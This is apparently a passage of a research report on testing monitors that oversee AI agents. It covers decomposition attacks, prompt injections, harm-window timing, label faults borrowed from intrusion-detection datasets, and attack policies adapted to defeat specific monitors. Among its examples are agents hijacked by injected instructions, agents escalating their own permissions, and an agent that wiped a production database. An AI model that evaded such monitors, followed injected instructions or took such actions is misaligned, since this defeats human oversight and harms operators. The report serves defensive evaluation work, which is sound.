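- 2,828 transcripts with an injected instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 and ignores in 947.

The requests and injections came from earlier datasets. One model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote most of the rest of the transcripts, including the simulated tool results. The main pattern held across the ten models tested as monitors, but this doesn't rule out a quirk in the transcripts.

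Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 used general-purpose models with different instructions and different views of the transcript, and three used guard models. One of the 14 was the content monitor from the first section, which rated the tasks of the whole conversation together. Its AUC fell from 0.96 on decomposition attacks to 0.52 on injections. The action monitor read the same text but rated only the agent's current action, and it did well on both kinds of attack.

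The content monitor failed on injections because the benign transcripts, in which the agent ignores the malicious instruction, still contain it. The monitor rates content, and it gave 63% of these transcripts the top score. If the benign transcripts had contained no injection, it could probably have done well just by detecting the instruction.

The result therefore depends on defining harm as something the agent does. A tester who instead wanted to know whether hostile text had reached the agent would label all 2,828 transcripts as positive. Most of the 947 transcripts in which the agent behaved well would then count as misses for the action monitor, because it passed them.

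The guard models also did worse on injections than on decomposition attacks. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, and Qwen3Guard's from 0.90 to 0.63. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's own policy list raised Llama Guard's AUC on decomposition attacks by 0.015 and made no real difference on injections.

### The harm window

The AUC gives credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript, even one that comes after the damage. To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues marked three points in each harmful transcript:

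- E, the agent's first commitment to anything concretely harmful
- O, its first commitment to the attacker's overall goal
- X, the first tool call at or after O, which carries out the goal.

The harm window runs from E to X, and a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside it. Their worked example is a decomposition attack on a company, with 72 messages numbered from 0 to 71:

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
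|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts looking up public information about the company | Early |
| 14 | Drafts a deceptive email to employees | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email (E) | In the window |
| 32 | Sends it | In the window |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | Commits to sending company data to the attacker (O) | In the window |
| 68 | Makes the tool call that sends the data (X) | In the window |
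| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

This window is 44 messages long. The median window is ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for injections, where the agent usually follows the injected instruction in a single step.

A flag at message 67 counts as much as one at message 25, even though by message 67 the emails have gone out and the agent has used a stolen password. The window therefore shows whether a monitor could have stopped the agent from reaching its final goal, but gives little information about how much harm the monitor would have prevented along the way.

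### High recall with poor timing

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, or one minus the miss rate. The table compares recall when a flag anywhere in the transcript counts with the share of harmful transcripts whose first flag fell inside the window. The monitor was always Gemma 4, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| Monitor | Decomposition: flagged at all | Decomposition: in window | Injection: flagged at all | Injection: in window |
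|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the current message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads everything, rates the content | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| Reads everything, rates the current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then rates them | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On decomposition attacks, three of the four monitors flagged more than 90% of harmful transcripts, but all four flagged fewer than half of them in the window. These figures somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each column on the test data. When they fixed the threshold beforehand on separate benign transcripts, the quotation monitor's first flag came in the window in 37.8% of harmful transcripts, too early in 52.0% and too late in 1.9%. It never flagged the remaining 8.3%.

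Nearly all the lost credit therefore comes from early flags, and it is debatable whether these are mistakes. The researchers examined 21 of them. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting the deceptive email, that the labels deliberately exclude. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was unjustified. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. The content monitor often lost credit by flagging the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

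Other tests credit flags at different times. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) credits only flags raised between the agent's first unauthorised step and three steps after it. Gu and colleagues count any intervention up to the last preventable step, which they place at the first irreversible action. In the example, that would probably be message 32, when the emails go out. A flag at message 14 would then succeed and a flag at message 51 would fail, the reverse of Pramod and colleagues' verdicts. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a measure that credits any intervention before the first hazardous step, so even a flag at message 1 would count.

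Gu and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that people can reasonably disagree about when the evidence becomes sufficient, whereas the irreversible action fixes the last preventable step. This is an advantage, but crediting every early flag also rewards monitors that flag almost everything, unless testers report false positives too.

Felicia and colleagues tested such a monitor, a program that looks for 847 fixed patterns. It flagged 86.1% of the transcripts in which the agent went wrong, but also 77.8% of clean transcripts. In the bad transcripts, its flags came on average five steps before anything had happened, and only 23% of its detections fell within the three-step window, close to the 24% expected from random timing. A language model given a safety prompt flagged 95.4% of the bad transcripts and 5.6% of the clean ones, and 89% of its detections in the bad transcripts fell within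 the window.

The percentages in the window leave out missed transcripts, so a monitor that catches very little can still score highly. Multiplying them by recall corrects this and gives about 20% for the pattern matcher and 85% for the language model. The size of the gap is less certain than which of the two monitors is ahead. On a larger set, built from templates that the researchers had also used in development, the language model's share in the window was 59% and its false-positive rate was 36.4%.

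Testers can avoid part of this dispute by reporting what share of harmful cases was flagged early, in time, late or never, and the false-positive rate on benign cases. An operator who welcomes early warnings can then add the early and in-time shares.

### Disputed labels

Reasonable testers also disagree, apart from timing, about how to score cases where a user asks for something harmful and the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues made three copies of each of 548 harmful decomposition transcripts, each identical to the original up to the point where the agent refuses to continue. The agent refuses at E in one copy, at O in another and usually somewhere between them in the third. If it refuses at E, it has done nothing that the benchmark counts as harmful, so any flag is a false positive.

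The monitors produced many of these. At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary benign transcripts, the monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the refusals at E on most models. They were almost always reacting to earlier steps rather than to the refusal itself. The content monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the refusals on the nine models for which it had a usable threshold. It often treated the refusal as further evidence of malice, and on most models it rated the refusal between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

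An operator might reject this label, since the user asked for help with something harmful and may try again. Pramod and colleagues accept that a monitor has grounds for suspicion here, but object that the flag uses up review time without preventing anything. Under a threat model of persistent users, a flag on a refused request is useful, but it is a false alarm if the threat is harmful action by the agent. It seems best to keep refusals as a separate class with its own flag rate, because adding them to either the harmful or the benign cases changes the ranking of monitors.

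A comparison also needs a rule for failed attempts. Gu and colleagues treat a refusal as safe but count an attempted irreversible action as harm, even when the tool reports failure. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in a physical environment, separates the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes from the share in which the harm happens. Only the first is a fair measure of detection, because a clumsy agent can lower the second without any help from the guardrail.

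Preparation is harder to classify. Pramod and colleagues do not count public research, or drafts that the agent never sends, as concretely harmful actions. Under this rule, their labeller found no such action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful decomposition transcripts. They left these transcripts out of the recall and timing figures but kept them as harmful cases when calculating the AUC. Gu and colleagues treat intervention as justified from the first concrete sign of preparation. Their rule favours monitors that infer a plan from its early steps, whereas the stricter rule favours those that wait for a harmful act.

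Felicia and colleagues call an agent rogue if it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, whatever the reason, so honest mistakes count. Their opening example is a coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database during a routine task. Pramod and colleagues told the two monitors that read the whole conversation to rate how "malicious" the tasks or the action was. A monitor following this instruction is less likely to flag an accident than a classifier that checks whether the user authorised a command. Including accidents among the harmful cases therefore favours permission checks over monitors that look for bad intent.

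Raters disagree even with written rules. Claude Opus 5 placed E in Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, with no human annotators. When a second instance of the same model rated 40 of the harder transcripts, the two chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, matched the original label exactly in only 27 of the 40. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, rather than where it happened.

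Felicia and colleagues report better agreement among human reviewers about which step was the first unauthorised one, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the reviewers were authors of the paper, and the model that wrote the transcripts was instructed to misbehave at a chosen step. That step was probably easier to find than the start of a harm that builds up gradually.

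With exact agreement as low as 67.5%, a difference of a few percentage points in timing could come from the choice of rater. Testers can check this by scoring every monitor against each rater's labels separately. If the ranking changes, it is still unclear which monitor has better timing.

### One row per threat

Sometimes a comparison across threats does produce an overall winner. In the table of recall and timing, the monitor that reads everything and rates the current action does better in all four columns than the one that reads only the current message, so it detects more whatever the mix of decomposition attacks and injections.

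If each mechanism is better on a different threat, the overall result depends on how common the threats are. The quotation monitor's first flag falls in the window in 49.5% of decomposition attacks and 90.0% of injections, against 43.3% and 94.9% for the action monitor. If a share w of attacks are decompositions, the quotation monitor is ahead when

49.5w + 90.0(1 − w) > 43.3w + 94.9(1 − w),

which means when w is greater than about 0.44. An operator with good evidence about the mix can calculate a weighted average and choose. Without such evidence, the benchmark's own proportions would decide the winner, and they reflect only how many transcripts the researchers could make.

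A weighted average also requires the same definition of harm, the same deadline and the same unit of analysis for every threat. The threshold must be one that an operator could use without knowing in advance which attack is coming. For the action monitor, the most sensitive threshold within the 10% limit was 1.2 on injections and 8.2 on decomposition attacks. At 1.2, the monitor would flag more than 10% of ordinary tasks with several requests, and at 8.2 it would probably catch fewer than 99.7% of injections, so it may not achieve both good results with a single threshold.

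Mo and colleagues likewise found that different kinds of threat need different decision boundaries, which a single guard model struggles to learn. Their system sends each case to a specialised guard. Such a system can fairly use several thresholds in a comparison, as long as the test includes the cases it sends to the wrong guard.

In all other cases, the right result is a table with one row per threat and no overall winner, because an average would hide differences between threats. In Felicia and colleagues' test, the language model's share of detections within the three-step window was 100% for supply-chain attacks, destructive actions and the hijacking of computing resources, but 78% for data theft and 72% for privilege escalation, in which an agent gives itself extra permissions. With only about 18 transcripts per category, the margins of error reach 19 percentage points, so the order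 of neighbouring rows means little. A rule-based monitor in the same test flagged 24% of bad transcripts overall, but none in two of the six categories.

Some rows need an entry other than a percentage. Several of Pramod and colleagues' monitors score only messages from users and tools, but the harm window for an injection contains only the agent's messages. These monitors could not have earned credit for timing on injections, however well they scored the messages they saw. "Cannot detect by design" is a more accurate entry than 0%, though an operator who expects injections still needs another way to detect them.

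## Keeping test cases valid as they age

A test can become less valid over time even when testers agree on the threat and the labels. To compare a new monitor with last year's, testers need to run both on the same cases. But attackers and AI systems change, so a fixed set of cases gradually stops resembling what an operator faces. Developers also tune their mechanisms until they do well on a published set, and its cases can end up in the training data of later models. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, describe the same dilemma in intrusion detection, where static datasets become less representative as they age but fair comparisons need data that doesn't change.

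### Why researchers kept using old data

For two decades, much of the research on network intrusion detection relied on data from the 1998 DARPA trial. The KDD Cup 99 contest turned that trial's traffic into a table with one row of statistics per connection. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) reports that more than 75% of the records were duplicates. If the training and test data contain copies of the same record, a detector can succeed by memorising it. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 test attacks are copies of training attacks, and a detector catches all 750 copies but only 100 of the other 250 attacks. Its miss rate is 15% on the full set and 60% without the copies. A later version, NSL-KDD (2009), removed the duplicates but kept the old simulated attacks.

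Saini and colleagues also cite Alshamy and colleagues' review of 39 studies from 2017 to 2020 that applied machine learning to intrusion detection. Of these studies, 66% used KDD Cup 99 or NSL-KDD, and 46% used KDD Cup 99, with its duplicate records. Both datasets were still in significant use when Catillo, Pecchia and Villano called them outdated in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (2023).

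Researchers had understandable reasons for this. Someone with a new detector could compare it with dozens of published ones only by using the same data. The data also came labelled and needed little preparation, and Catillo and colleagues note that such datasets attract citations. Real traffic was hard to get because it contains private information, and labelling it takes experts, who may disagree. However, Goldschmidt and Chudá found 89 public datasets from before 2024, and suspect that the larger problem now is that few researchers know about them.

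The comparisons were also less fair than they looked. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that many datasets have no official division into training and test data. Each research group makes its own, so two papers that name the same dataset may report results on different parts of it.

### Faults in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CIC-IDS2017 to address the problems of older datasets. It contains five days of simulated traffic, both as raw packets and as a table of about 2.8 million flows, each a statistical summary of the packets in one connection. By April 2023, the paper that introduced the dataset had more than 2,300 citations.

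Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen were among the first to check the dataset closely, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. They read the source code of the program that built the flows, tried to reproduce the labels and inspected the raw traffic by hand. The program treated a connection as finished after the first closing signal, although a TCP connection normally ends only when both sides have sent one. The last packets of many connections therefore became separate flows with the same label as the original. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

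The labels had a different problem. The creators had labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack's time window as an attack, without checking what it contained. Many of these flows carried no data from the attacker. In the botnet class, for example, the controlling machine had rejected two out of three connections from infected computers. One denial-of-service tool was also faulty because it signalled the server to close each connection, even though the attack depended on keeping it open.

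Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and relabelled the empty ones as "attempted" attacks, which they counted as benign. They then trained and tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the original and corrected versions. Precision in the table is the share of flagged flows that really belong to the class.

| Attack class | Flows, before → after | Recall, before → after | Precision, before → after |
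|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 → 738 | 45% → 99% | 92% → 100% |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 → 151 | 85% → 91% | 70% → 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 → 27 | 11% → 67% | 52% → 100% |
| Port scan | 158,842 → 159,023 | 99% → 97% | 99% → 96% |

Overall accuracy was 99% both times because the classes that changed most were tiny. The cross-site scripting result is weak evidence because it rests on about seven test flows. Some of the improvement also came from treating failed attempts as benign, which is partly a decision about what counts as harm and not purely a correction of errors. But the botnet result also had a clear technical cause. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise aborted connections, which were common in the botnet class, instead of botnet traffic.

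This first correction missed other errors. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, describe a second correction, in which Lanvin and colleagues removed duplicate packets and found unlabelled port scans in Thursday's traffic. The scans accounted for about 64,000 flows, roughly 18% of the traffic that the first correction had labelled benign for that day. A perfect detector would have flagged them all, and testers using the first correction's labels would have recorded a false-positive rate of about 18%.

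Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, then documented many more errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They had to reverse-engineer the labelling rules before correcting and publishing them. By then, researchers had been using the data for years. Catillo and colleagues complain that several corrected versions now coexist, which makes it hard to keep experiments up to date.

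### High scores on faulty data

In one experiment, these faults seemed to make little difference to detectors. Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on five versions of CIC-IDS2017: the original, the corrections by Engelen's and Lanvin's groups, and two they built themselves with another program. The forests separated attacks from benign traffic with more than 98% accuracy for every version on all four days with attacks. Pekar and Jozsa could not confirm the large improvements reported for the earlier corrections.

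Recall was less stable. On Tuesday's traffic, it was 77% for the original and at least 99.8% for each of the other versions. On Thursday's, it was 88% for the first correction and 99.9% for the second, but the two versions had very different sets of attacks. The first correction had 222 attack flows that day and the second had 64,407, nearly all of them the newly labelled port scans. Attacks were so rare in the first correction that missing 12% of them barely affected accuracy.

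The experiment is good evidence that researchers can't tell from high scores whether a dataset is sound, and Pekar and Jozsa warn that high performance may mask flaws. But it doesn't show that the flaws are harmless, because each forest was trained and tested on the same version and could learn its errors. If port scans are labeled benign in both the training and the test data, a detector that lets them through is scored as correct. To measure the harm, researchers would have to train a detector on the original version and test it on a corrected one.

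High scores also make detectors hard to compare. If every detector is about 99% accurate, small differences between them may come from the remaining label errors or from chance.

### Trivial detectors and "design smells"

In *Castles Built on Sand*, D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested extremely simple models on 17 of the popular datasets to find out how easy the datasets were. Each model makes a single comparison, such as checking whether the average packet is larger than a certain size. The researchers trained one model for each column of a dataset and averaged the outputs of those that did better than chance. The table gives the AUC of this average for some of the datasets.

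| Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| USB-IDS-1 (denial-of-service attacks) | 1.00 |
| CIC-MalMem2022 (malware) | 1.00 |
| CIC-IDS2017 after the first correction, by attack class | 0.97–1.00 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.93 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.78 |
| CTU-13 and CIDDS-001 | 0.50 |

On USB-IDS-1, one comparison on one column was enough for an AUC of 0.999, so the same score from a new neural network is very weak evidence of its ability. NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 were harder, which D'hooge and colleagues attribute to official test sets that contain attacks missing from the training data. More varied data also made detection harder. When they pooled attacks from several datasets and removed some suspicious columns, the AUC for distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 0.999 to 0.84.

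A dataset can be flawed even if the simple model's AUC on it is only 0.50. D'hooge and colleagues think no method could do well on CTU-13 or CIDDS-001 in this form, because the few remaining columns have almost the same values for attacks and benign traffic. A high AUC can be legitimate, since some attacks are easy to detect. Testers need to check whether the column the simple model uses has anything to do with the attack.

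*Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) describes a model that used only one network setting, the amount of data a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection. It detected one type of denial-of-service attack almost perfectly in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. In CIC-IDS2017, a model that used the same setting detected no flows from the same type of attack. The setting probably reflected the machines in the simulation rather than the attack.

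*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of "design smells", by analogy with "code smells", the signs of questionable design in software. Flood's thesis develops the idea. A smell is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that a result is wrong. The paper examined seven datasets and found six kinds of smell. The last column of the table suggests what each kind might look like in tests of AI oversight.

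| Design smell | Example in network data | Possible equivalent in AI transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | All denial-of-service attacks hit the same web page. | One prompt template produced every case of a type of harm. |
| Highly dependent features | A packet counter differs between attacking and normal machines. | One model wrote the harmful transcripts and another wrote the benign ones. |
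| Unclear ground truth | Routine background traffic has an attack label. | Every message in a malicious user's session has a harmful label. |
| Wrong labels | Whole stages of an attack have a benign label. | The agent causes harm in a transcript labelled benign. |
| Traffic collapse | Attacks on closed ports all fail in the same way. | The agent refuses at once, so most "attacks" are nearly identical. |
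| Artificial diversity | Network errors make identical attacks look different. | Random tool errors make copies of one attack look different. |

Flood also examined 38 papers that used these datasets and found that almost all took the data as they were, which could have serious consequences. For example, one neural network detector with 100 inputs per connection was 99.7% accurate on denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017, but a random forest with three inputs did equally well. Every attack requested the same page, so 97% of the replies were within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size that never occurred in benign traffic.

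Another method, designed to detect unfamiliar attacks, had used the time of each flow as an input, although each attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 took place within a short period. Flood measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection. On the original data, removing the time reduced the score from 0.87 to 0.12 for password guessing and from 1.00 to 0.05 for infiltration attacks. On corrected data without the time, the score was 0 for password guessing and 0.996 for infiltration. Testers therefore can't assume that faults inflate every score by a similar amount.

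### Altered attacks and unseen attacks

A clean dataset still contains only attacks that somebody already knew about. Labelled examples of new attacks are scarce, so researchers sometimes substitute altered versions of known ones. Zaro (2026) originally planned to do this in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. He added a test on unseen attack families only to check that the altered attacks behaved like new ones. The two behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the paper.

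Zaro used the version of CIC-IDS2017 corrected by Liu and colleagues and removed another 385,000 duplicate flows, or 18%. He trained four detectors and set their thresholds to flag 1% of benign traffic. In one test, he altered known attacks by several methods, changing only measurements that an attacker could influence, and recorded the lowest detection rate. In the other, he removed one family of attacks from the training data, retrained the detector and tested it on that family. He repeated this for six families, and ran everything five times with different random samples.

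| Detector | Known attacks caught | Altered attacks caught | Unseen families caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (also made of decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost would have tied in a comparison that used only altered attacks, but the forest caught almost twice as many attacks from unseen families. The two neural networks swapped ranks between the two tests. Detection of altered attacks is still worth measuring because it indicates how a detector handles small variations, but it can't replace a test on unseen families. The gap also appeared on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where the three detectors that Zaro tested caught between 28.5% and 83.3% of attacks from unseen families. The 1999 DARPA trial found a similar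 difference between old and new attacks.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. All four detectors caught every distributed denial-of-service attack when that family was left out of training, probably because the training data still contained ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which look similar. XGBoost caught only 10% of unseen port scans, although its AUC on them was 0.949. Results also varied between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about 25% in the other three, so a single run could have led to the conclusion that it catches most of them or that it misses most of them.

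A held-out family is a fair test of novelty only if it differs from the families in the training data. Flood re-examined a method for learning a new type of attack from 100 examples. The method had scored about 88% on UNSW-NB15, compared with 82% for a simpler neural network. Many records in the supposedly new family closely resembled records in the others. After Flood removed the overlapping records and some suspicious columns, the method's lead over the simpler network shrank from six percentage points to 1.5. The simpler network came out slightly ahead when Flood trained it for longer.

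### Building a test set of AI transcripts

None of these studies tested monitors on AI transcripts, but the same precautions make sense there. One important difference is that testers have to repair the transcripts themselves. A researcher can delete a revealing column from a table of network flows, but a language model that reads a transcript sees all of its text.

Before running a real monitor, testers should try trivial detectors, like the one-byte program that Mahoney and Chan ran on the DARPA data. These detectors could use the number of messages, the length of the first message, the formatting or the name of the model that wrote the transcript. Testers can also train a simple word-counting program on half of the transcripts and test it on the rest. It may pick up real signs of harm, so testers should read the words it relies on most. With 200 harmful and 200 benign transcripts, a detector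 with no useful information will usually have an AUC between about 0.44 and 0.56. If transcript length gives an AUC of 0.85, the set needs repair. If repair is impossible, testers can at least publish the trivial detector's score beside the monitors' scores.

Next, people should check the labels by hand. Flood did this for network data by grouping near-identical flows, picking one from each group at random and finding it in the raw traffic. For transcripts, testers could form groups by template or by the sequence of tools the agent used, and read one transcript from each in full. They should also read a random sample of the benign cases, because even a few wrong labels there can reverse a ranking. Let e be the share of "benign" cases that are really harmful, f a monitor's true false-positive rate and m its miss rate on the mislabelled cases. Testers will then measure a false-positive rate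 of

(1 − e) · f + e · (1 − m).

Suppose that 1% of the cases labelled benign are actually harmful. Monitor A has a true false-positive rate of 0.5% and misses 10% of harmful cases, while Monitor B has a true false-positive rate of 0.8% and misses 50%. A is better on both measures, but testers would measure a false-positive rate of 1.4% for A and 1.3% for B, because A flags more of the mislabelled cases. If people read 300 randomly chosen transcripts labelled benign and find no errors, the true share of wrong labels is probably below 1%. For a review budget of 0.1%, they would need to check that the share is below 0.1%, which would mean reading about 3,000 transcripts.

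Testers should then match every harmful transcript with a benign one of similar length from the same source, which means the same model, tools, type of task and method of generation. They can create such a pair by taking one transcript and changing only the step that makes it harmful. However, the matched benign cases no longer resemble an operator's normal traffic, so the false-positive rate on them may be higher or lower than in normal use. Testers should therefore use the matched pairs to compare how well monitors recognise harm, and a separate set of real benign sessions to estimate the false-positive rate.

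The last step in building the set is to hold out whole families of attacks, because a random split would put variations of one attack on both sides. The held-out families should not influence anything a developer can adjust, including the training data and the examples and wording in a monitor's instructions. For instance, a developer might see cases of data theft and sabotage, while the testers hold out cases in which an agent gives itself extra permissions. Testers should then rotate which families are held out, repeat each test several times and report the results for each family separately. They should also check for overlap, since the same tool calls may occur in two families with different names.

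Testing on unfamiliar attacks is harder when a monitor is built on a general-purpose language model, because the model's training data may include descriptions of any published attack. The safest choice is attack families that became known only after the model's training cutoff. If there are none, it is more accurate to call a family "unseen during tuning" than "new".

### Retiring and replacing the set

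Some test cases should stay private. Even if no transcript leaks, developers can fit their mechanisms to a test by submitting many versions and keeping the best. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true miss rate of 20%, and the test has 100 harmful cases. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will have a measured miss rate of about 12.5% on average, just by luck. Someone with no stake in the result should hold the private cases, limit the number of submissions and return only total scores. Developers can practise on a public set made in the same way. If a monitor does much worse on the private set than on the public one, and its competitors don't, it has probably been fitted to the public cases.

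Secrecy makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the data as they did with the DARPA trials and CIC-IDS2017. Testers can address this by giving each set of cases an expiry date. They keep the cases private while the set is in use, then publish them with the labelling rules and the code that generated them. Outsiders can then look for mistakes before the next version repeats them.

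Testers should announce the expiry date when they release the set. Otherwise it will probably stay in use for as long as people want to compare their results with earlier ones. No study has established the right period, but AI agents change so quickly that a year seems a sensible maximum. Some events should end it sooner:

- Operators report a serious type of attack that the set doesn't contain.
- The leading mechanisms all score close to the maximum.
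- Someone publishes the private cases.
- The thresholds no longer produce the intended false-positive rate on recent benign sessions.

The last of these can happen quickly. When Zaro set thresholds on earlier traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on later traffic from the same five-day dataset, the false-positive rate was 1.4% to 1.6% instead of the intended 1%. An expired test set is still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken a monitor, but good results on it are no longer evidence about current threats.

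If testers replace the test set without rerunning old mechanisms on the new version, they can't tell whether a change in results comes from the mechanism or the cases. Suppose Monitor A missed 20% of harmful cases on last year's set, and Monitor B misses 15% on this year's. B seems five percentage points better. But if A misses 30% on the new set, B is actually 15 points better, and the new cases are harder for A by 10 points.

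To rerun old monitors later, testers need to archive each mechanism's exact model, instructions and thresholds. Companies sometimes withdraw hosted models, so at least one monitor in every comparison should use a model whose files the testers can keep. Testers should first run each old monitor with its original threshold to measure what an operator who had changed nothing would experience. They should then run it again with the threshold reset to the shared review budget, so that they can compare it fairly with newer monitors.

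When testers correct a set that is still in use, they should also give each corrected version its own number and rerun the earlier mechanisms on it. It helps to make one type of repair at a time, as Engelen and colleagues did when they fixed the flows first and then the labels. In their test, recall on botnet traffic fell from 45% to 40% after they repaired the flows, then rose to 99% after they changed the labels.

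## Choosing the attack policy

Even with correct labels and recent cases, a test's difficulty depends on the attack policy, the procedure that produces the harmful cases. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the deployment and the tasks fixed and found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending on the attack policy. Two competing mechanisms may differ by much less than that, so a careless choice of attacks can easily decide which one scores better.

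### Common and adapted attacks

Testers can run the same attacks on every mechanism or adapt the attacks to each one. A common set is easy for other people to rerun, and it shows which mechanism stops more of a particular collection of attacks, such as those already in circulation. Adapted attacks show how well each mechanism holds up against someone who has studied it and is trying to get past it.

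A common set of attacks may favour a mechanism they were not built for. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. Researchers developed existing attacks against existing defences, so the attacks may work badly on a new defence even if it is weak. The invented miss rates below show how much this can matter.

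| Attack set | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in circulation | 8% | 15% |
| Attacks adapted to A | 35% | 20% |
| Attacks adapted to B | 12% | 30% |

B would look 15 percentage points better if testers ran only the attacks adapted to A, and A would look 18 points better if they ran only those adapted to B. A fair test with adapted attacks compares A's 35% with B's 30%, because each mechanism then faces the attacks built for it. B is slightly better by that measure, but A is better against the attacks in circulation.

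Attacks adapted to a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent that ran on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack took control of the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest attack developed for that model did so in 81%. The agent had no separate monitor, so the tests measured only its own resistance. The team developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from keeping only the attempts that happened to work.

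*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for defences against prompt injection. The defences that did best on fixed attacks let up to 50% of adapted attacks succeed. The adapted tests used only 40 cases, selected as vulnerable, because running every adapted attack on every case was impractical. The rate on the full set would probably be lower.

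People in the anti-malware industry disagree about whether testers should create attacks. *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), prohibits creating new malware for tests because testing must not endanger the public. In a separate document, AMTSO (2018) gives arguments on both sides and notes that parts of the dispute go back decades. The concern also applies to AI, since a working attack on a deployed monitor could help real attackers if it leaked. But testers can run adapted attacks in a closed environment and keep them private, and without these attacks nobody would know how well a mechanism works against a determined attacker.

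Testers should therefore report both results, in separate columns. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, comes close to this. Every classifier faces the same strong set of attacks, and when the software flags a result as possibly unreliable, the organisers run additional attacks adapted to that classifier. For AI safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise lists tests on existing datasets and attempts by people to defeat the safeguards (red-teaming) as useful evidence. It also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of this evidence.

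If there isn't enough money to adapt attacks to every mechanism, testers can use the common set to eliminate the worst ones. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to unadapted attacks necessary but far from sufficient, so a monitor that misses 60% of old, public attacks doesn't need a harder test. But testers shouldn't eliminate a close second, because in the table that would remove B, which does better when the attacks are adapted.

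### Equal knowledge, effort and attempts

Adapted attacks differ between mechanisms, so the comparison is fair only if the attackers had equal opportunities. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which a good threat model already contains. By default, they assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A password meets both conditions, but a monitor's instructions probably don't, because the operator would need to write and test new ones after a leak.

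Attackers should get the same kind of documentation for every mechanism. If they can read the developer's instructions for one mechanism but have to guess them for another, the second will look stronger than it is. Feedback is harder to equalise. A classifier that blocks a command reveals its verdict immediately, whereas a monitor that alerts a human reviewer may reveal nothing to the attacker. This is a real advantage of the monitor, so the main test should give attackers only the feedback they would get in actual use. A second test with full feedback can show how much the monitor depends on concealing its verdicts.

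Spending unequal effort on attacking two mechanisms can reverse their ranking. Suppose that Mechanism A misses 14% of attacks after 10 hours of attack development and 38% after 40 hours, while Mechanism B misses 20% after 10 hours and 22% after 40. If A's developer spends 10 hours attacking A and 40 hours attacking B, the published miss rates will be 14% and 22%, and A will look better, even though its miss rate is 16 percentage points higher than B's after 40 hours on each.

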